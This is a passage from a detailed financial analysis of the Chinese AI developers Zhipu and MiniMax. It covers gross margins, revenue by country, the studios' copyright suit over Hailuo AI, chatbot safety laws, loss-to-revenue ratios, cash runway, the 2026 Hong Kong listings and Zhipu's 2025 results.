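Small changes in that decision would greatly affect the Open Platform's margin, because its costs are so low. If MiniMax had assigned 10% of its inference bill, or $3.8 million, to the Open Platform instead of the apps, the Open Platform's margin would have been 45% and the apps' margin 15%. The Open Platform's share of gross profit would have been 55% instead of 86%, and the company's overall margin would have stayed at 23.3%.

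How MiniMax divides its computing costs between inference and training also affects its overall gross margin. In the same period, it spent $142.4 million on computing for training, nearly four times what it spent on inference, and counted it as research. If 5% of this had actually been spent on serving customers, the gross margin would have been 10%. There is no evidence in the accounts that MiniMax misclassified these costs, but its gross profit is small compared with both the training and inference costs.

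A third uncertainty is whether MiniMax's direct costs include serving products that earned nothing. The company says its inference costs relate to "commercialized products and services". The MiniMax app had 2.2 million monthly users in 2024 but no revenue until 2025. If the cost of serving those users was left out of direct costs for 2024, that year's margin looks better than it otherwise would, and the later improvement looks smaller.

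### Countries and large customers

MiniMax moved from a mostly Chinese customer base to a mostly foreign one in a single year.

| Share of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainland China | 80.8% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| Singapore | 0.0% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| United States | 16.6% | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Elsewhere | 2.6% | 15.9% | 28.4% |

Singapore's share is surprisingly large for a country of about six million people, probably because it includes advertising revenue. MiniMax assigns app revenue to countries by billing address, and Singapore supplied $7.7 million in the first nine months of 2024. The Open Platform earned only about $0.1 million from all foreign markets in that period, so nearly all of Singapore's total must have come from the apps. But app users worldwide paid only $3.6 million, so at least $3.9 million of the Singapore revenue must have been advertising,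 presumably billed to an intermediary there that showed adverts to users in many countries.

MiniMax's largest customer in 2024 was almost certainly buying advertising space. It paid $9.4 million, which is more than the Open Platform's entire revenue of $8.7 million and too much for an individual user to have spent on an app.

The table therefore does not reliably show where MiniMax's users live. An American who chats on Talkie for free and sees adverts may add to Singapore's revenue rather than the United States'.

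The Open Platform's foreign business was newer than that of the apps, which earned about 82% of their revenue abroad. The platform's revenue from outside mainland China grew from $0.1 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $7.8 million in the same period of 2025, while its Chinese revenue rose by about 30% to $7.6 million. Foreign customers accounted for about four fifths of the platform's revenue growth.

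MiniMax counts a customer of the Open Platform as paying once it has used at least $50 worth of API calls in the period. It had about 2,500 paying customers in the first nine months of 2025, up from 400, and average revenue per customer fell from $14,813 to $6,167. MiniMax presents the lower average as a sign that smaller customers were joining, which seems right, since revenue still grew 2.6-fold. The average is probably a poor guide to what a typical customer spends, though, because the revenue includes licences and reserved computing as well as API calls.

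MiniMax quickly became less dependent on a few customers as its apps grew. Its five largest customers supplied 60.5% of revenue in 2023, 44.1% in 2024 and 21.7% in the first nine months of 2025, when the largest alone supplied 14.7%, or $7.8 million. Zhipu's five largest supplied 40.0% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Alibaba is both an investor in MiniMax and a customer, and MiniMax's directors considered the fees it pays to be in line with market practice.

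### The film studios' lawsuit over Hailuo AI

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other studios sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*, they allege that Hailuo AI supplies users with images and videos of characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Shrek. They accuse MiniMax of copying the characters and of being responsible for its users' copying.

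MiniMax denies both claims. It argues that it doesn't perform the deliberate act that direct infringement requires, because Hailuo produces a picture only when a user asks for one. It answers the second claim by saying that Hailuo is a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and that the company gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

MiniMax estimates that it could owe at most $75 million in statutory damages. The complaint lists about 500 registered films and television programmes, and American law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful. MiniMax's directors consider this outcome extremely remote, partly because the same character can appear in many registrations that a court might not count as separate works. The sum is over four times Hailuo's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but about 7% of the $1,046.2 million that MiniMax had available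 at the end of September, before it raised money in the listing.

Losing the case could cost MiniMax more than $75 million. As an alternative to that sum, the studios ask for their actual losses and MiniMax's profits from the infringement. They also want their legal fees and an injunction, which could be the larger danger because Hailuo supplied a third of revenue. MiniMax expects a court to order it, at most, to block particular outputs, and it argues that the studios' characters do little to attract users.

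On 19 December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax because 90 days had passed since they filed it. The studios replied that delivering the legal papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, Bloomberg Law reports. The case continued, and MiniMax's companies asked the court to dismiss it on other grounds. The studios said in a filing that MiniMax should not be allowed to "wish away" the claims, MLex reported on 1 May in *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026).

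Judge Blumenfeld rejected the defendants' motions to dismiss the studios' case later that month, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains his reasoning. The defendants, a Shanghai company and a Singapore company, had argued that an American court had no power over them. The judge found that an application to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States was enough of a connection. He also held that copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the film it appears in, and that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in Hailuo's training and in its output.

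MiniMax had promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram. The judge found this enough to support the claim that MiniMax had encouraged users to infringe. The advertising also casts some doubt on the directors' view that the characters do little to attract users.

The advertising may matter even more because of a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. In a similar case against the image generator Midjourney, the studios argue that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If they are right, the claim about Hailuo's advertising would survive too.

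A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the May ruling doesn't establish that MiniMax infringed any copyright. No later decision appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. The ruling did let the claim about training proceed, and that claim could bring a different kind of expense. MiniMax warned investors that if a court found its use of training data unlawful, it might have to remove the data and retrain its models.

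### Chatbot laws and Talkie

Talkie's legal risks concern its users' safety, especially children's. Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) says it competes in the United States with Character.AI, another app for chatting with virtual characters. MiniMax told investors that people had sued other AI companies over chatbots that allegedly contributed to users' self-harm or suicide, and that it could face similar claims. It also warned that regulators or app stores might require age checks or restrict distribution.

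New York and California were among the first states to regulate such apps. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. California has further rules for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit images. Legislatures in many other states took up similar bills in 2026.

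These laws seem to clearly cover Talkie, since they apply to chatbots that keep up a continuing, humanlike relationship with a user. Showing reminders costs little. Lawsuits are the greater financial risk in California, where users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. By comparison, the average paying user of Talkie and Xingye spent about $5 in nine months. Age checks could also shrink the audience for adverts, which supplied 60% of the two apps' revenue.

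The App Store removal gives some idea of how a restriction on distribution would affect MiniMax. The company says that Apple gave no reason for the removal, and that it changed some of Talkie's features before the app returned. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, or roughly a million over the two months. That is small beside the 51.0 million new users Talkie and Xingye gained in the first nine months of 2025, but the removal was temporary and applied only in certain countries. A lasting restriction in the United States could do more damage than the $10.9 million of American revenue in the accounts suggests, because that figure probably omits much of the revenue from advertising shown to Americans.

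## How much each company lost for every dollar of revenue

Zhipu and MiniMax each had a net loss of more than $10 for every $1 of revenue in some periods, but they didn't both do so in any period that the two prospectuses share. Zhipu's net loss was 9.5 times its revenue in 2024 and 12.4 times in the first half of 2025. MiniMax's was 15.2 times its revenue in 2024 and 9.6 times in the first nine months of 2025.

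Both companies report their net loss as a percentage of revenue. Zhipu's was 1,235.3% for early 2025, and MiniMax's was 1,524.2% for 2024. The claim that both lose well over ten times their revenue probably comes from putting these two figures side by side, even though they cover different periods.

### The ratios by period and measure

The tables below show four measures of loss divided by revenue. Zhipu states its cash burn as a monthly average, so the table shows that average multiplied by the number of months, then divided by revenue. The ratios use unrounded figures where the companies give them.

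| Zhipu (million yuan) | Net loss | Adjusted net loss | Operating cash outflow | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143.7 ÷ 57.4 = **2.5** | 97.4 ÷ 57.4 = **1.7** | 68.2 ÷ 57.4 = **1.2** | 36.0 ÷ 57.4 = **0.6** |
| 2023 | 788.0 ÷ 124.5 = **6.3** | 621.0 ÷ 124.5 = **5.0** | 648.0 ÷ 124.5 = **5.2** | 1,270.8 ÷ 124.5 = **10.2** |
| 2024 | 2,958.0 ÷ 312.4 = **9.5** | 2,465.6 ÷ 312.4 = **7.9** | 2,244.9 ÷ 312.4 = **7.2** | 2,334.0 ÷ 312.4 = **7.5** |
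| First half of 2024 (unaudited) | 1,235.6 ÷ 44.9 = **27.5** | 1,030.2 ÷ 44.9 = **22.9** | 994.7 ÷ 44.9 = **22.1** | – |
| First half of 2025 | 2,357.9 ÷ 190.9 = **12.4** | 1,752.0 ÷ 190.9 = **9.2** | 1,327.2 ÷ 190.9 = **7.0** | 1,963.8 ÷ 190.9 = **10.3** |

| MiniMax ($ million) | Net loss | Adjusted net loss | Operating cash outflow | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 269.2 ÷ 3.46 = **77.8** | 89.1 ÷ 3.46 = **25.7** | 64.5 ÷ 3.46 = **18.6** | 65.9 ÷ 3.46 = **19.0** |
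| 2024 | 465.2 ÷ 30.5 = **15.2** | 244.2 ÷ 30.5 = **8.0** | 258.5 ÷ 30.5 = **8.5** | 260.7 ÷ 30.5 = **8.5** |
| Jan–Sep 2024 (unaudited) | 304.3 ÷ 19.5 = **15.6** | 170.2 ÷ 19.5 = **8.7** | 195.6 ÷ 19.5 = **10.1** | – |
| Jan–Sep 2025 | 512.0 ÷ 53.4 = **9.6** | 186.3 ÷ 53.4 = **3.5** | 209.4 ÷ 53.4 = **3.9** | 211.3 ÷ 53.4 = **4.0** |

MiniMax had no revenue in 2022, so the two companies can be compared over full years only for 2023 and 2024. Measured by adjusted net loss, both lost less than $10 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and in their latest periods. Both burned more than $10 in cash per dollar of revenue in 2023, but Zhipu spent about half of that cash on equipment, leases and investments, and MiniMax only began to earn revenue that May. Both also had net losses of more than $10 per dollar of revenue in their part-year figures for 2024, which cover six months at Zhipu and nine at MiniMax.

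Zhipu's first-half ratios are high partly because customers accept more of its installations later in the year. The most recent twelve months in each prospectus give a fairer comparison. The figures for those months are the 2024 totals, minus the early part of 2024, plus the same months of 2025.

| Loss per unit of revenue, latest twelve months | Zhipu, to June 2025 | MiniMax, to September 2025 |
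|---|---:|---:|
| Net loss | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Adjusted net loss | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Operating cash outflow | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Over a full year, the order by net loss reverses, with MiniMax losing more than $10 per dollar of revenue and Zhipu less than $10. Their revenues for the twelve months were almost equal, at 458.4 million yuan for Zhipu (about $64 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar) and $64.5 million for MiniMax. Zhipu's loss per dollar of revenue fell further by the end of 2025, to about $6.50, based on the annual figures in Yicai Global's *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

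### Why the measures differ so much

The charge on investors' pre-IPO shares accounts for most of the difference between MiniMax's net loss and its adjusted net loss. In the first nine months of 2025, this charge was $313.5 million, or $5.87 for every $1 of revenue, out of a net loss of $512.0 million. Zhipu's charge was 429.3 million yuan, or 2.25 yuan for every yuan of revenue, out of a loss of 2,357.9 million yuan.

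MiniMax's charge can change quickly because it depends on the company's valuation. In the two months after September 2025, the recorded value of investors' shares rose from $2,321.2 million to $3,091.7 million, which MiniMax attributes mainly to a higher valuation. The increase of $770.5 million exceeded MiniMax's net loss for the previous nine months.

Share-based pay is larger relative to revenue at Zhipu than at MiniMax. Zhipu's rose from 4.2 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 158.9 million in the first half of 2025, or 0.83 yuan for every yuan of revenue. MiniMax's was $8.6 million, or 16 cents per dollar. Zhipu's adjusted loss excludes this cost, so the adjusted ratio of 9.2 makes its losses look somewhat smaller.

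In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's operations used 424.8 million yuan less cash than its adjusted loss. More than half of the difference came from a 238.3 million yuan increase in what Zhipu owed suppliers and others, which saves cash only until Zhipu pays them. Depreciation probably explains much of the rest. Zhipu buys some of its computing hardware and spreads the cost over several years, so it continues to record the expense after it has paid for the hardware. Depreciation on property and equipment was 270.3 million yuan in 2024, or 87% of that year's revenue.

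MiniMax's operations used slightly more cash than its adjusted loss, partly because gains on its investments reduce the loss without bringing in operating cash. The company also paid down what it owed for advertising and other expenses, though it took longer to pay its cloud suppliers, averaging 92 days in the first nine months of 2025, up from 74 in 2024.

Zhipu's cash burn was 10.3 times revenue, while its operating cash outflow was 7.0 times. The difference of 636.6 million yuan went to equipment, leases and investments. Current assets other than cash rose by 440.7 million yuan in the same six months, which suggests that investments were a large part of it. If investments accounted for the entire rise, Zhipu's burn by MiniMax's definition would have been about 8.0 times revenue. Counting investments in cash burn had the opposite effect in 2022, when Zhipu's burn was only about half of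 its operating cash outflow, presumably because it sold more investments than it bought.

### What the money went on

The next table shows each company's costs per unit of revenue in its latest period, and the net loss that remains after subtracting the revenue.

| Per unit of revenue | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct cost of supply | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Research and development | 8.35 | 3.37 |
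| Selling and marketing | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Administration | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Charge on investors' pre-IPO shares | 2.25 | 5.87 |
| Other costs, less other income | 0.19 | −0.57 |
| Revenue | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| **Net loss (rounded)** | **12.35** | **9.58** |

Excluding the charge on investors' shares, Zhipu loses more than MiniMax because it spends more on research. Zhipu's research spending was 835% of its revenue, compared with 337% for MiniMax. Over the latest twelve months, when their revenue was about equal, Zhipu spent 2,930.9 million yuan (roughly $407 million) on research and MiniMax spent $230.6 million.

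#### Computing and staff

Most of MiniMax's research budget pays for computing. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent the following amounts:

| MiniMax's research costs, Jan–Sep 2025 | $ million | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloud computing for training | 142.4 | 79.0% |
| Staff | 28.5 | 15.8% |
| Share-based pay | 6.3 | 3.5% |
| Travel, professional fees and other | 3.0 | 1.7% |
| **Total** | **180.3** | **100%** |

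Training here includes experiments and large-scale testing as well as the final run that produces a model. MiniMax rents the computing power for training from cloud providers and owns almost no equipment. Its property, mostly office equipment and fittings, was worth $1.1 million at the end of September. Its training bill rose by 38% from the same months of 2024, while its spending on research staff barely changed.

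MiniMax's pay gives a rough idea of how Zhipu's research budget was split between staff and computing. MiniMax had around 300 people in research, so its staff costs come to about $127,000 per person a year. Zhipu had 657 researchers at the end of June 2025. At the same rate, they would have cost about 300 million yuan in the half-year, or 19% of the 1,594.7 million yuan research budget. Even if all of Zhipu's share-based pay also went to researchers, more than 1.1 billion yuan, or about 70%, would be left for computing and smaller items such as preparing data. Zhipu's salaries may be quite different, but they would have to be several times MiniMax's for staff to become the largest cost.

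On this estimate, Zhipu spent about 6 yuan on research computing for every yuan of revenue, compared with $2.66 per dollar at MiniMax. Zhipu attributes the growth in its research costs to a larger team and to buying much more computing services and hardware.

MiniMax's research costs fell from 712.9% of revenue in the first nine months of 2024 to 337.4% in the same period of 2025, which the company presents as a sign of efficiency. It cites its M1 model, released in June 2025. The model's reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) took about three weeks and, according to MiniMax, cost much less than at most competitors.

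MiniMax's ratio of research spending to revenue isn't much evidence that it was getting more capable models for its money. Research spending rose by 30%, and the ratio fell only because revenue rose by 175%. MiniMax may well have been getting better models for its money, but it was spending any savings on more training, and its adjusted net loss grew from $170.2 million to $186.3 million.

#### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

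Zhipu's heavy spending on computing makes it vulnerable to anything that restricts its supply of computing power. On 16 January 2025 the US Department of Commerce added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, so companies now need a licence to supply them with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules.

Zhipu says it did not rely on any of the restricted items between 2022 and June 2025, and its directors expect no material harm as long as the United States doesn't extend the restrictions. Zhipu also warned that it depends on outside companies for computing, and that interruptions or price changes could hurt its results. If computing for research had cost 10% more in the first half of 2025, the extra expense would have been about 0.6 yuan for every yuan of revenue, more than Zhipu's gross profit.

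The accounts don't show whether the listing raised Zhipu's costs. Research spending was 86% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but it was already growing quickly before January.

Zhipu has since reported progress with Chinese chips. In its announcement of the 2025 results, it said its models run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading international ones. In the first half of 2026, it used a cluster of Chinese chips to serve very large numbers of requests for the first time, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. Both statements concern inference, so they only partly address the risk. Training needs many chips to work together for long periods, and it was probably the larger part of Zhipu's computing bill in 2025.

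MiniMax reported no material effect from export controls. It uses some American service providers for its international business but believes it could replace them with others of similar quality and price.

#### Marketing

Zhipu spent more on selling and marketing than it earned in revenue. These costs were 387.5 million yuan in 2024, or 124% of revenue, and 208.6 million in the first half of 2025, or 109%. Zhipu attributes the increase to a larger sales team and more advertising. The spending was high for a company that earned most of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from fewer than a hundred installation customers. Some of the advertising was presumably for its free apps and cloud service, and the spending may have helped attract customers who only paid later.

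MiniMax, by contrast, cut its selling and marketing costs from $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $39.3 million in the same period of 2025, or from 274% of revenue to 74%. The company says it relied less on paid promotion and more on the products themselves to attract users.

MiniMax's apps gained 96.9 million users in the first nine months of 2025, up from 65.4 million in the same months of 2024, while promotion spending per new user fell from about 80 cents to 37 cents. Much of the growth came from Hailuo AI, which gained 36.6 million users in the 2025 period after having hardly any in the 2024 period. Talkie and Xingye gained slightly fewer users than in the 2024 period.

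The saving had not yet reduced MiniMax's cash payments. The company paid $53.5 million for marketing and promotion in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $52.4 million it paid a year earlier, probably because it was still paying bills from the end of 2024. It had recorded $33.6 million of selling and marketing costs in the last quarter of 2024, compared with an average of $13.1 million a quarter in 2025.

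### The losses without research

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax could have made a profit at its 2025 size by selling its existing models and no longer training new ones, because gross profit did not cover marketing and administration. The common defence that AI developers' losses are a choice therefore did not apply to either company.

| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 (million yuan) | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 ($ million) |
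|---|---:|---:|
| Gross profit | 95.4 | 12.5 |
| Selling and marketing | −208.6 | −39.3 |
| Administration | −185.2 | −22.1 |
| **Result without any research** | **−298.3** | **−48.9** |
| Loss per unit of revenue | 1.56 | 0.92 |

Zhipu's administrative costs were unusually high, partly because of the listing and perhaps also because much of the new share-based pay went to managers. Without any share-based pay or listing expenses, Zhipu would still have lost at least 121.7 million yuan, or 0.64 yuan per yuan of revenue. MiniMax would have lost about $43 million without those expenses.

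The trend is more encouraging for MiniMax. Its loss excluding research spending fell by more than two thirds from its 2024 level of $3.20 per dollar of revenue. Zhipu's rose from 0.70 yuan per yuan of revenue in 2023 to 1.10 in 2024, and was 1.02 over the twelve months to June 2025.

This calculation is harsher than a true test of the existing business, because a company that stopped research could also cut marketing and administration. But competitors would soon overtake its models. Chinese developers were cutting prices and releasing new models every few months, and customers who pay by the token can switch easily. Some research spending is therefore closer to a cost of keeping current revenue than to an investment in growth, although the accounts don't separate the two.

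### How long the money would last

Zhipu had 8,943.1 million yuan available at the end of October 2025. At the 327.3 million yuan a month it burned in the first half of the year, this would last 27.3 months, until early 2028. MiniMax had $1,046.2 million at the end of September, which would last about 37 months at the $27.9 million a month it expected to burn.

The final prospectuses give the companies' own estimates, which match these. MiniMax's final document raises the expected burn slightly, to $28.1 million.

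| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Available funds | 8,943.1 million yuan | $1,046.2 million |
| Assumed monthly burn | 327.3 million yuan | $28.1 million |
| Duration without the listing | 27.3 months | 37 months, to October 2028 |
| Expected net proceeds of the listing | 3,785.3 million yuan | $468.7 million |
| Duration with the proceeds | 38.9 months | 54 months, to March 2030 |

The press estimated that Zhipu had less than a year of money left by counting only the 2,552.0 million yuan of cash it held at the end of June, enough to last 7.8 months. Zhipu counts a much larger sum because it also includes short-term investments and bank credit.

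They were less mistaken than they look, though, because bank credit probably made up more than half of Zhipu's October total. In June 2025, all of its current assets, including unpaid customer bills, came to only 3.74 billion yuan. Little new money from investors seems to have arrived between then and October. Excluding the charges on their shares, Zhipu's debt to investors had already grown by about 8.05 billion yuan from the start of 2023 to June 2025, close to the 8.36 billion it reported raising in all its private funding rounds. Bank credit, borrowed or undrawn, is the most likely source of the remaining 4.9 billion yuan or so of the October total.

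Without this credit, Zhipu would have had enough money for about a year at most before the listing. The banks had committed to lend the money, so counting it as available was reasonable. But unlike selling shares, borrowing to cover losses adds interest and a repayment date. The listing was therefore more important to Zhipu than an estimate of 27 months suggests.

The assumed burn is just as uncertain. Zhipu assumes it will hire few additional people and make no large capital investments. Its burn rose by 68% between 2024 and the first half of 2025, and another rise of that size would shorten the 27.3 months to about 16. But the burn of 327.3 million yuan a month includes purchases of investments. At 254 million yuan a month, the burn implied by the above estimate of 8.0 times revenue, the same funds would last 35 months.

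MiniMax burned an average of $23.5 million a month in the first nine months of 2025. Its forecast average of $27.9 million a month for the whole year implies about $41 million a month in the last quarter. At that rate, its funds would last 25 months instead of 37.

There was no clear sign of such an increase by the end of November. MiniMax's cash, deposits and short-term investments had fallen by $39.6 million in two months, or about $20 million a month. This may understate the spending, since some long-term investments could have come within a year of maturity and been reclassified as short-term, but the forecast looks cautious.

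### What each company would need to become profitable

Zhipu told investors that it would become profitable by growing revenue faster than costs. It planned to improve its models, find customers in more industries and benefit from the growth of the Chinese market. It also promised more efficient research, tighter control of administrative costs, and marketing focused on its cloud service. It gave no date for becoming profitable, and it expected a much larger net loss in 2025 than in 2024.

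MiniMax's plan similarly relies on a growing market, more capable and cheaper models, more ways to charge users of its apps, and an efficient organisation. The company argues that a developer normally needs two or three years of research before its models can earn much. It expected research spending to keep rising in absolute terms and net losses to continue for the foreseeable future.

If Zhipu kept its research, marketing and administrative spending at the level of early 2025 and earned the same 50% gross margin, it would need about 21 times its revenue to break even. MiniMax would need about 19 times its own. The two results are close because MiniMax spends much less relative to revenue but keeps only 23 cents of each dollar after direct costs.

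The market forecasts in the prospectuses imply growth of about the same size. Frost & Sullivan expected Chinese institutions' spending on large language models to grow from 4.7 billion yuan in 2024 to 90.4 billion in 2030, a 19-fold increase. If Zhipu kept its share, its revenue would be about 6.0 billion yuan in 2030. At a 50% gross margin, that would leave a gross profit of 3.0 billion, but Zhipu was already spending at a rate of 4.0 billion a year on research, marketing and administration in early 2025. To cover that spending, it would have to win a larger share of the market, earn a higher margin or spend less than it did in 2025. Moving towards its cloud service would make the margin harder to raise, because that service was still making a small gross loss.

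MiniMax cites a forecast that the world market will grow from $10.7 billion in 2024 to $206.5 billion in 2029. If it kept its share of about 0.3%, its 2029 revenue would be roughly $590 million. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent on research, marketing and administration at a rate of about $322 million a year. At that rate, it would need a gross margin of about 55% to break even on $590 million of revenue. The Open Platform and enterprise services already had a gross margin of 69.4%, but the apps had one of 4.7%. Becoming profitable therefore depends heavily on selling much more through the Open Platform without lowering its margin, or on making the apps far more profitable. MiniMax would also have to hold research spending at its 2025 rate, which it expected to exceed.

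## The listings and the full-year 2025 results

The IPO prices valued Zhipu and MiniMax at about HK$52 billion each, roughly 100 times the revenue for the latest twelve months in each prospectus.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|
| First day of trading, 2026 | 8 January | 9 January |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165.00 |
| New shares sold | 43.0 million | 33.6 million |
| Share of the company sold | 9.7% | about 10.7% |
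| Proceeds before costs | HK$5.00 billion | HK$5.54 billion |
| Value of the company at the offer price | HK$51.8 billion | about HK$51.8 billion |
| Value ÷ revenue of latest twelve months in prospectus | 102 | 103 |
| Value ÷ 2025 revenue | 65 | 84 |

The prices and the numbers of new shares come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. MiniMax's total of about 314 million shares is estimated from its share price and market value at the end of May.

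Demand was strong enough that the underwriters of both offerings used their over-allotment options in full, selling about 15% more shares. MiniMax had also fully used a separate option to enlarge its offer. It received HK$5.29 billion (about $679 million) after costs, compared with the $468.7 million estimated in its prospectus. At the rate of cash burn assumed in the prospectus, this would last 24 months instead of 17. Both companies planned to spend most of the money on developing models.

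MiniMax's shares rose 109% on their first day, to HK$345, according to *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). At that price the company was worth about HK$108 billion, or 175 times its 2025 revenue. Zhipu's shares also rose on their first day.

### Were the shares worth the price?

The offer prices are easier to defend on forecasts than on past revenue. At those prices, Zhipu was worth a little under 8 times the 6.0 billion yuan of revenue it would have in 2030 if it kept its market share, and MiniMax was worth about 11 times the $590 million it would have in 2029 on the same assumption. Investors often pay such multiples for software companies, but neither developer had a software company's margins.

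Zhipu argues that the value of its business depends on how capable its models are and how many tokens customers use. It says a developer with a better model can charge more while use keeps growing, and it pointed to its price rises in early 2026 as evidence. Asked when MiniMax would become profitable, its founder, Yan Junjie, replied that the industry's core issue was still how to develop faster, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*.

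Both companies' shares soon traded far above their offer prices. MiniMax's shares reached HK$1,330 in March amid enthusiasm for AI agents, valuing the company at about 675 times its 2025 revenue. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). GLM-5.2 had come second in a ranking of AI models for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

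Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 that month. The Eastmoney article dates the peak to 22 June, while Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast After USD5 Billion* (2026) gives 26 June. At the peak, Zhipu was worth about 1,600 times its 2025 revenue and nearly 200 times the revenue projected above for 2030. Its sales were growing much faster than that projection assumed, but justifying the peak price would still have required many more years of such growth.

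Private investors valued DeepSeek, a prominent competitor, at less than Zhipu's market value. In mid-June, DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round at a valuation that may have exceeded 400 billion yuan, according to the 21st Century Business Herald article *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). Zhipu's market value was then about HK$740 billion (640 billion yuan).

By 16 October MiniMax's shares had fallen to HK$185.10, close to their offer price, and Zhipu's to HK$524.50. According to 东方财富网, MiniMax's shares fell partly because investors focused more on the business itself and became less willing to pay extra just because few model developers were listed. It adds that competition had moved towards coding while MiniMax was working on video, speech and music as well as text, and that the company's strategy seemed to waver.

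MiniMax's shares had fallen 86% from their peak and Zhipu's 82%. Because the falls were so similar, a cause common to both companies, such as the fading scarcity premium, probably explains most of the decline. MiniMax's weaker position in coding may help explain why its shares never rose as far as Zhipu's.

Trading in only a small fraction of each company's shares also contributed to the high market values. Chinese company law bars Zhipu's pre-listing investors from selling their shares for a year after the listing, so most of its shares were off the market. A subsidiary of the delivery company Meituan, for example, held 17.2 million of these shares in June. They were worth HK$2.0 billion at the offer price and about HK$28.6 billion on 17 June, but because the subsidiary could not yet sell them, its continued holding is no evidence that Meituan thought the price was right.

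### Zhipu's 2025 results

Zhipu's revenue rose by 132% in 2025, to 724.3 million yuan. Subtracting the first half shows how quickly the business changed in the second.

| Zhipu (million yuan) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On-premise revenue | 161.8 | 372.2 | 534.0 |
| Cloud revenue | 29.1 | 161.3 | 190.4 |
| **Total revenue** | **190.9** | **533.4** | **724.3** |
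| Cloud share of revenue | 15.2% | 30.2% | 26.3% |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44% | 48.8% |
| Cloud gross margin | −0.4% | 22% | 18.9% |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 | 1,585.7 | 3,180.4 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,360.3 | 4,718.2 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 1,430.0 | 3,182.0 |
| Adjusted net loss ÷ revenue | 9.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Cloud revenue was 5.5 times as high in the second half as in the first, and it made up about 30% of second-half revenue. This higher share is not a seasonal effect like the one in early 2024, because customers accept most installations in the second half, which would lower the cloud share. Most of the cloud revenue seems to have come from customers paying for what they used. Zhipu books subscription revenue over time, and it booked only 56.4 million yuan of its entire 2025 revenue that way. Subscriptions therefore supplied at most 30% of cloud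 revenue, even though Zhipu's coding subscription had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time it published the results.

The cloud business now earned a gross profit, which Zhipu attributes to more efficient inference, larger scale and higher prices. But overall gross margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025. The first reason Zhipu gives, the growing share of cloud sales, explains little of the fall. If installations had kept their 2024 margin of 66.0%, the overall margin would have been about 54% even with the larger cloud business.

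The main problem was installations, whose revenue doubled in 2025 while their direct costs tripled, from 89.7 million yuan to 273.3 million. Zhipu says it used more staff and other resources to meet customers' needs, and calls the decline in margin temporary. The margin was about 44% in the second half, which made installation look more like project work and less like selling a licence.

Zhipu also introduced new revenue categories, but they cover the same two businesses as before. "Open platform and API" is exactly the old cloud business, and the other three categories add up to on-premise deployment. One of those three, "enterprise-level agents", covers systems that use a model to carry out a customer's business tasks, and it brought in 165.7 million yuan.

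The adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell steeply from the first half of 2025 to the second because revenue grew while research spending stayed almost the same. The full-year ratio of 4.4 is a fairer measure because it evens out seasonal swings. That ratio excludes 558.3 million yuan of share-based pay, up from 23.6 million in 2024.

#### Unpaid bills and bank credit

The annual accounts also break down what others owed Zhipu, which the prospectus figures left unclear. Customers owed it only 100.2 million yuan at the end of 2024, about a third of that year's revenue, so most of the large receivables total for 2024 came from other items. By the end of 2025, customers owed 339.2 million yuan, or 47% of revenue. Zhipu had set aside 36.0 million yuan against bills it might not collect. After deducting such allowances, bills more than six months old had grown from 3.1 million yuan to 39.9 million.

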